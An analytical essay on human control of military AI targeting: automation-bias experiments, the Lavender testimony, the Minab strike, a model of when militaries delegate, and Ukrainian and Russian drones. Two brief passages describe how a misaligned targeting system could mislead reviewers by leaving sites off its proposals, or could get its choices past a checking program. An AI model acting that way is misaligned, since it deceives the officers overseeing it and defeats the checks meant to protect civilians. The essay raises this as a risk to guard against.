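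Even careful reviewers can only veto what the software proposes. If an army could strike 5,000 sites and its software proposes 500, the reviewers may reject 50 bad proposals, but they never see the 4,500 sites that the software left out. A misaligned system could protect certain sites by leaving them off the list, and every target it did propose could still look reasonable.

Some advocates of military AI would rather delegate openly. Keith Dear, who runs an AI centre at Fujitsu, argued on a panel that once AI outperforms people at applying the law of war, withholding that authority from it becomes unethical. Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control* reports that he called keeping a person in the loop as war speeds up "a choice to lose". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, warned on the same panel that people are more likely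 to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. Dear's proposal has one advantage over nominal human approval, which is that the AI would have to be shown to outperform people before it was given authority. Software that officially only recommends targets can end up making the decision without passing the tests that US policy requires of autonomous weapons.

### Experiments on automation bias

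Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

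Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the probability of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

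But changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to an adviser. Those who got every practice round right later changed their answers on the AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm deferring does.

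Kahn and colleagues measured the harm more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task, and the researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the public in 9 per cent, but these shares appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

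The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust of AI a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably inflated, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the answer that the AI then recommended, and so had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the paper counts 516, nearly all of them.

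The lower error rate among cadets supports the sceptics because it suggests that military training can protect judgment. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

Less reassuringly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who trusts such a description is relying on the military's testers, and the Pentagon's independent testing office has lost about half its staff.

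The experiments also made independent judgment easier than it is in a headquarters, because participants answered before they saw the advice. A reviewer working through a target list sees the software's answer first. The experiments also could not test errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied these in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that was supposed to alert them to important events. When the computer failed to flag events that appeared on both groups' gauges, the students who had it missed about two-fifths of them, while those without it missed almost none.

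### The testimony about Lavender

The best-known claims about nominal approval in war concern Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. The army had reportedly approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right in about 90 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

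If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would have identified only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds-long reviews was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they argue the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

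The review times remain disputed. The testimony came from anonymous people who said they had done the work, and the military had an obvious interest in denying it. Both accounts could be partly right if the rules required a full examination and some units skipped it. In Kahn and colleagues' explanation, a human still makes a decision, but earlier in the process. A commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate makes a real policy decision without deciding whether any particular man on the list is a militant.

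### What is known about Minab

Death counts vary for the American strike that hit the school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media said 168 children were killed, but may have confused the number of children with the total. Bloomberg's sources counted 123 children killed. The research group Airwars has documented the victims' names and ages, and more than 100 were schoolchildren, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

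Early reports blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that officials had the wrong intelligence and thought the building was an arms depot. One of its sources described initial confusion about why the building was on the target list. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign also attributed the error to humans.

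In the autumn, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

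Maven's recommendation is credibly reported but unconfirmed. The three outlets that repeat it all rely on Bloomberg, so they count as one account, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. The role of other software is even less clear. CNN's sources said Anthropic's Claude had helped flag potential targets in the war, while a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude had not drawn up target lists.

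It is also unclear how long anyone looked at this target before approving it, which matters most for whether the approval was nominal. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the mistake resembles the errors of omission in the flight experiment, because staff took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. A longer check could well have revealed the mistake, since a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

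The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so the enemy's speed did not cause the rush. The Trump administration's order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets, according to Bloomberg's sources. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), or about 340 a day, a third of the first day's pace. The ten hypothetical reviewers would have had 14 minutes per target on an average day, but less than five on the first. The administration may have had good reasons for its schedule, since surprise has military value. But the schedule was still a political choice, and political leaders are among those sceptics expect to protect human control.

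### The hearing of September 2026

At a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time.

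Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. He added that investigators may be unable to work out afterwards why a complex system made a recommendation. That would weaken both the review and the threat of punishment, because an officer could say the recommendation had looked sound and nobody could show otherwise.

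Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, was more cautious about blaming AI. He said AI can also verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that if commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine is working within limits people set. He asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all.

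The witnesses described a danger but offered little evidence of how often it occurs. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said one reason is that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers. In May, according to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

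### What would make approval real

The commission opened its hearing with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had a moment to look, saw the men for himself, and had the authority to say no.

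A reviewer at a headquarters needs the same things. *Meaning-less Human Control* would also require operators to understand a system's weaknesses and how it chooses targets. Time is the easiest condition to check, because software can record when a reviewer opens and closes each target. A commander could also limit the daily list to what the staff can properly examine, which would be 240 targets instead of 2,400 in the earlier example.

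Reviewers need information from outside the database that the software used, or a second officer will see the same outdated label as the first. Some targeting experts want programs to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine, according to The Decoder. Suppose 100 targets have outdated labels and reviewers alone would catch 40 and miss 60. If a program flags 80, reviewers who stay as alert as before would catch eight of the remaining 20. If they trust the program and stop checking the targets it doesn't flag, all 20 get through, which is still far fewer than 60. Civilians would then be safer even though people decided less. But this calculation assumes that the errors are accidental. A misaligned system that could influence both the targeting software and the checking program might get its choices past the check.

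Authority to refuse a target means little if officers face consequences for using it. An officer who rejects forty targets may have to explain to a general why the day's total fell short, while one who approves a bad target will probably never hear about it. The law may hold the second officer responsible, but no American officer is publicly known to have been disciplined over an AI-assisted strike.

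Without records of refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether a review is real or a formality. There is little public evidence of what militaries measure, and the American evidence suggests that even more basic records are missing. The US military says it cannot tell whether it used AI in particular airstrikes, so it probably cannot calculate how often officers refused what the software proposed. The Pentagon must report to Congress on civilian casualties each year, but it does not have to identify AI's role. At the hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that it should. The Senate's draft defence bill would require records of how autonomous weapons choose targets, but those records would not show how long a person spent on the review.

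A refusal rate is also hard to interpret alone, because few refusals may mean the software is good. Airport security services project false images of weapons onto screeners' displays and count how many the screeners notice. A headquarters could plant 20 false targets among 2,400, with a safeguard to stop anyone from striking them. If reviewers caught five, they would probably be catching about a quarter of the real errors too. If they had also correctly rejected 12 real proposals that day, about 36 bad ones would have got through. A commander could run this test within a week, but after a result like that he would have to slow down in the middle of a campaign.

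## How these restraints hold in a war for national survival

A commander will find it much harder to slow down in the middle of a campaign if he expects the enemy to be in his capital by the end of the month than if the worst result is a longer campaign. Most of the American evidence on restraint comes from conflicts with Iraq, Iran or North Vietnam, in which the United States could fail without ceasing to exist, but the catastrophe scenarios often involve a war for national survival.

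### A model of the decision to delegate

A simple model, with invented numbers, helps to sort the restraints. Let S be the stake, meaning how much worse defeat would be for the state than victory. Let g be the gain in the chance of winning from faster decisions, and e the loss in that chance from the machine's errors. Let F be the fixed cost to officers, in law and in their careers, of handing over the decision. A military delegates if

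(g − e) × S > F

Suppose that g is 0.05 and e is 0.03, so delegation raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, and that F is 10. In a limited war with a stake of 100, the gain is worth 0.02 × 100, or 2, which is less than F, so the military refuses to delegate. In a war for survival with a stake of 1,000, the same gain is worth 20, which is more than F, so the military delegates. The decision changes at a stake of 500, where the gain equals F, even though the machine and the law are the same in both wars.

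If errors do more harm than speed does good, the military refuses to delegate, whatever the stake. With e at 0.06, delegation is worth −1 at a stake of 100 and −10 at a stake of 1,000, even before counting F, so a larger stake strengthens the case for refusing.

Fear of punishment is part of F. Losing a command hurts an officer about as much in a large war as in a small one, so this fear counts for less when the country's survival is at stake. Fear of fratricide or uncontrolled escalation is part of e, which is multiplied by the stake, so its weight grows with the stake.

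| Restraint | Place in the model | As the stake grows |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability, dismissal, lost promotion | F | Shrinks in comparison |
| Pride in command, posts and budgets | F | Shrinks in comparison |
| Fratricide and brittle systems | e | Grows, but so does the value of speed |
| Uncontrolled escalation | e | Grows, as long as the state has more to lose than the war |
| A ruler's fear of a coup | A separate stake for the ruler | Depends on whether his army or the enemy threatens him sooner |

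In a war for national survival, both a machine's mistakes and its successes matter more, so fear of hitting friendly forces restrains a military only while the machine does more harm than good. The US Air Force's limits on Patriot in 2003 reduced protection very little because the batteries had no more missiles to stop. Against an enemy who fired hundreds of missiles, each aircraft lost by mistake would matter more than in 2003, but so would each missile that got through.

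Errors that kill enemy civilians hardly count toward e unless they drive away the state's allies or make the enemy fight harder. Officers avoid such errors mainly because of the legal and career consequences, which matter less as the stake grows. A state fighting for survival would therefore have a stronger reason to fix a machine that shoots down its own aircraft than one that mistakes schools for barracks.

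### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that leaders know g and e, which they rarely do. F gives them some protection against their own mistakes. At a stake of 100, they delegate only if they believe the machine adds more than ten percentage points to the chance of winning. At a stake of 1,000, the threshold falls to one point. If a general thinks a machine adds two points when it adds nothing, he will keep his officers in charge at the lower stake and hand over to the machine at the higher one. Testing could correct his estimate, but urgent need is the usual reason for cutting tests short.

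Officers take the blame for a machine's mistakes, while the state bears most of the harm from defeat. A government that wants officers to delegate more could promise them immunity for those mistakes, or punish defeat so harshly that nobody worries about a reprimand. Stalin had the general who commanded his western front shot in July 1941, within weeks of the German invasion. An officer who expects to be shot for losing will delegate to a machine if he thinks it improves his chances at all.

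A state close to defeat has less to lose from a machine's errors. Suppose a state's leaders think a new system is equally likely to raise their chance of winning by five percentage points or lower it by ten. A state with an even chance of winning should refuse the system, because it would lose 2.5 points on average. A state with only a 2 per cent chance can lose at most two points, so it would gain 1.5 points on average and should try the system.

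This reasoning fails if something worse than defeat can happen. A nuclear war could kill most of a population that would have survived an occupation, and the false alarms of the Cold War suggest how a machine's error might start one. Fear of escalation should therefore last longer than fear that a machine will prove brittle, provided leaders still care what happens to their people after they lose power.

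Delegation is also usually partial. A general can let software choose targets for one hour or in one valley, as navies use their automatic guns only to defend a ship. This keeps e small while gaining some of the speed, so a state under pressure would probably delegate in steps. Each step that went well would make the next easier to justify.

### Three forbidden methods in one war

The Second World War is a rough test, because the states that fought it abandoned some limits and kept others. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares three methods that governments had condemned between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and poison gas. Britain and Germany both wanted to keep the limits on all three when the war began. The limits on submarine attacks and bombing soon collapsed, but neither country used gas against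 the other's troops or cities.

International law required a submarine to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking it. Hitler ordered his captains to comply because he hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and America. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. U-30's captain said he had mistaken the liner for an armed ship, although the evening was clear and he was close enough to see that it had no guns. By October, German submarines were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

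In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. The Salmon surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required with merchant ships, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, so the Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it while submerged.

Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the right way to fight. German submariners had trained to attack trade and never to miss an opportunity. The Royal Navy believed in battleships, thought little of submarines and had not prepared its own to attack merchant ships.

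He explains the bombing of cities in the same way. In May 1940 British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach in Germany, possibly by accident the first time, and Germany did not retaliate in kind. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The Royal Air Force had taught for two decades that bombing could break an enemy's morale, while the German air force existed mainly to support the army. German restraint looks less impressive if we count the earlier attacks on Warsaw and Rotterdam, though historians disagree about whether those were lawful attacks on defended cities.

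Gas suited neither the German nor the British way of fighting. It would have slowed the fast armoured advances that German generals relied on. British army officers disliked a technical weapon that brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield, and the British air force did not want to give up space in its bombers for it. Both militaries therefore played down incidents that could have started a gas war. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, the German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. Moral objections do not explain German restraint at the front, since Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

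The stakes differed between countries and changed during the war, which weakens Legro's argument that they cannot explain these different outcomes because all the cases come from one war. Britain bombed Berlin while it expected an invasion, a threat Germany did not then face. The other two cases fit his argument better. A German captain broke the submarine rules on the first day of Germany's war with Britain, when Germany was in no danger of destruction, yet Germany did not use gas even when it faced destruction in 1945.

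### Whether fear of retaliation explains the gas case

Deterrence is the main rival explanation for why militaries refrained from using gas. Weekly (1988), in *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare*, ranks fear of retaliation as the most effective restraint, followed by the military's dislike of gas. The best evidence for deterrence comes from outside Europe, where Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

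British planning in 1944 also supports this explanation. In July, while German flying bombs were hitting London, military planners advised against using gas, mainly because it would probably lead to gas warfare across Europe. Churchill told them to reconsider. He wrote that he would not use gas unless "it was life or death for us" or it would shorten the war by a year. He also mocked the "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists" who objected. The Herald reports that his readiness to use gas appalled many of Britain's military chiefs.

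Churchill's conditions closely match S and g in the model, and his planners' objection was about e. The episode supports the sceptical reply, since military planners argued for restraint against a civilian leader who was impatient with it. But their argument was that gas would make Britain's position worse, and they might have lost it if Germany had been unable to retaliate.

Deterrence does not easily explain why both sides in the Second World War bombed cities but held back from using gas against each other. In a EuropeNow review of *Holding Their Breath*, the historian Richard Overy points out that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing the other's cities. He also thinks Britain and the United States might have used gas if they had believed it necessary. Military culture explains the difference better, because the Royal Air Force wanted to bomb cities and had little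 interest in gas.

Fear of retaliation and military culture probably worked together. Legro's 1994 article does not test deterrence as a separate explanation, but his 2000 chapter, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, gives it some weight. Legro attributes Germany's neglect of gas to its early victories and a shortage of raw materials, but he also writes that fear of Allied retaliation influenced its armed forces.

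Even a desperate state can evidently keep a limit until the end of a war if it sees little to gain from breaking it. In the last months of the Second World War, Germany had nerve gas that the Allies did not know existed. Yet it used scarce transport to move its chemical stocks out of the Allies' path, partly so that an accident would not give them a pretext to use gas. By then Germany also had few aircraft left to deliver gas, and its cities had no good defence against retaliation.

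Neither explanation gives much reason to expect militaries to refuse to delegate to AI. A state that used gas could expect gas on its own cities, whereas a state that lets software choose targets can expect its enemy to do the same, which is unwelcome but not the same kind of punishment. The cultural explanation depends on whether AI fits how a military already wants to fight. AI would offend American officers' idea of their profession only if it openly took command. Software that finds more targets faster suits them well, as the spread of Maven suggests, so it is more like the bomber than like gas.

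### What Ukraine has automated

Ukraine has been fighting to survive as an independent state since Russian troops advanced on Kyiv in February 2022, and it uses AI every day. It has gone furthest in automating tasks that jamming prevents people from doing. The radio link to a small attack drone often fails as the drone nears its target, and software can then steer the drone the rest of the way.

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes a CSIS study in which this guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 1,000 drones would score 750 hits instead of 150. An army could do the same damage with a fifth of the drones and far fewer crews, without anyone making decisions faster. However, the study draws on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who benefit from high figures.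 Such guidance was also rare at first. Ukraine bought about two million drones in 2024, of which 10,000 were AI-enhanced.

The shortage of troops adds to the pressure. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that Ukrainian front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30 per cent. A Russian unit called Rubicon hunts drone operators, and one Ukrainian brigade said it had lost up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. Late in 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days. People controlled them remotely and reloaded them every 48 hours.

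President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced in 2026 that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. Operations like this take soldiers out of danger, but the machines do not necessarily make any decisions. The Decoder notes that people steered the robots by remote control in a comparable attack near Kharkiv in December 2024.

Long-range strikes give software more to do. Experts told the news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that Ukrainian drones use AI to recognise targets deep behind Russian lines, where an operator can no longer fully control them. One expert expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He said an operator first guides the drone to the right area, and the drone then searches by itself. He warned that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre solo flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

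### What people in Ukraine still decide

The best-documented Ukrainian uses of automation are fairly limited. Software recognises objects, navigates without satellite signals and steers drones on their final approach. People choose where to send a drone, and in a typical strike a commander still decides whether to attack. CSIS expects software like Delta to eventually make decisions at every stage from detection to attack, which implies that it does not do so yet.

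Officials want to go much further. When Mykhailo Fedorov was defence minister, he said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". According to The Cipher Brief, he first wanted operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and ultimately wanted full autonomy. By September 2026 he had left office and was calling for an "Army of Robots". *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports his claim about the share of attacks that drones carry out. That figure includes drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target, so it does not measure autonomy, though it is sometimes cited that way.

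"Humanity is losing control, in my opinion, however subjective it may be," Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told The Daily Telegraph, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. He still commands the drones, which shows that an officer can fear a weapon and use it anyway when his country is under attack.

These statements make it hard to treat Ukraine as a case of institutional restraint. Commanders may be making the decisions because they insist on it, or because the machines are not good enough yet. Fedorov's plans suggest the second explanation, at least for drones. The presence of friendly troops near the front is another reason for human control, since a drone that confuses the two armies' vehicles may attack its own side. This risk is e in the model, and it will shrink as recognition software improves.

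### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. The drone had no communication antenna. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that people sent the drone towards the area and that it then chose its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks.

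All these reports rely on Ukrainian investigators and officials, who have an interest in the story. The missing antenna is still good physical evidence that nobody could have called the drone back. If the investigators are right, a person chose the neighbourhood and the drone selected its human targets there. That would mean Russia delegated a single attack to software, with no human in the loop after launch, but it wouldn't be evidence that Russia lets software run a campaign.

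The strike fits the model's prediction about civilians. The drone was over a Ukrainian city, so it was unlikely to hit Russian troops, and its errors did Russia little military harm. Only the threat of legal or career consequences would have protected the people at the petrol station, and no Russian officer had much reason to fear either. CSIS writes that Russia develops such drones without the ethical or regulatory limits that apply in the West.

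Comparing the two armies is also evidence against the idea that militaries give up human control simply because they have more to lose. Ukraine has more to lose than Russia, which invaded by choice and could withdraw and still survive as a state. Yet Russia seems to have gone further in letting drones choose their own targets. Russia's lower F could explain this even if its S is also lower. Ukrainian jamming could explain it too, because jamming makes drones that work without a radio link more useful, regardless of the law.

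### Two forecasts about command

Paul Scharre is among the best-known scholars who expect competition to erode human control. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, he warned that machines might eventually plan and carry out whole campaigns, leaving people little ability to control or end a war. This could happen even if no general wants it, if each side speeds up because it expects the other to. Scharre thinks governments can still prevent it by agreeing on limits.

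CSIS shares much of this forecast but is more enthusiastic about it. It expects people to move back from the front, first to remote-control stations and eventually to a supervising role. It argues that human operators will not keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions in future wars, and it wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect humans to remain in charge of strategy and command, and King expects the same for at least the next few years. Their best arguments still hold when national survival is at stake because they concern the chance of winning. If software cannot judge what a war is for, or if an enemy can fool it, letting it run a campaign makes victory less likely, and a state fighting for survival has the most to lose from that. The arguments about law and careers add little in such a war.

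The two camps disagree most about how a capable enemy would change the numbers. In Scharre's account, an enemy who delegates speeds up the war and makes human delay more harmful. If that raises g in the example from 0.05 to 0.10, the stake at which the military delegates falls from 500 to about 143. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, an enemy mainly creates confusion and deception. If the enemy learns to fool the machine, raising e from 0.03 to 0.06 while g stays the same, the military should refuse to delegate at any stake. Both would probably happen in a long war, and nobody knows which would happen faster.

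Scharre's forecast becomes more likely over time if machines keep improving. Cutting e from 0.03 to 0.01 lowers the stake at which delegation becomes worthwhile from 500 to 250, so militaries would begin to delegate in wars that do not threaten their survival. But improvement in one area may not carry over to another. Software can get much better at spotting tanks without getting better at judging whether an enemy's retreat is a trap.

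### What would prove each forecast wrong

Scharre would be wrong if two well-armed states fought a long war with reliable AI and at least one kept officers in real control of its campaign without this putting it at a disadvantage. A short war would be a weaker test, since armies usually begin with their peacetime procedures. A war in which the AI worked badly would also be a weaker test, because officers would have an obvious reason to refuse it.

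The forecast that humans will stay in command would be wrong if a state facing defeat let software choose its targets across a whole front and still fought better as a result after the enemy had spent months trying to deceive the software. A single desperate experiment would not be enough to disprove the forecast. If the state returned those decisions to its officers after a few disasters, Goldfarb and Lindsay could fairly count the case in their favour.

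Both sides must agree beforehand on what human control means for either test to work, because King counts even deference to AI as a human choice. The share of the software's bad proposals that officers stop would measure that control better than the signature on the order.

The war in Ukraine has not settled the dispute. Scharre's side can cite the drone in Zaporizhzhia and Fedorov's plans, while the other side can cite the commanders who still decide on most strikes. Both forecasts are mainly about who will direct whole campaigns, and neither army is known to have handed that job to software.

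What a state does before a war may matter as much as what it does under attack, because in the model, the value of delegating to a machine depends on how well officers could do the work instead. A headquarters with 2,000 trained targeting staff can switch off a system it distrusts and carry on more slowly. If it has cut that staff to twenty because the software was so good, switching the system off leaves most of the work undone, and it cannot train another 2,000 people in the first week of an invasion. Delegation then becomes much more valuable, even though the machine is no better than before.
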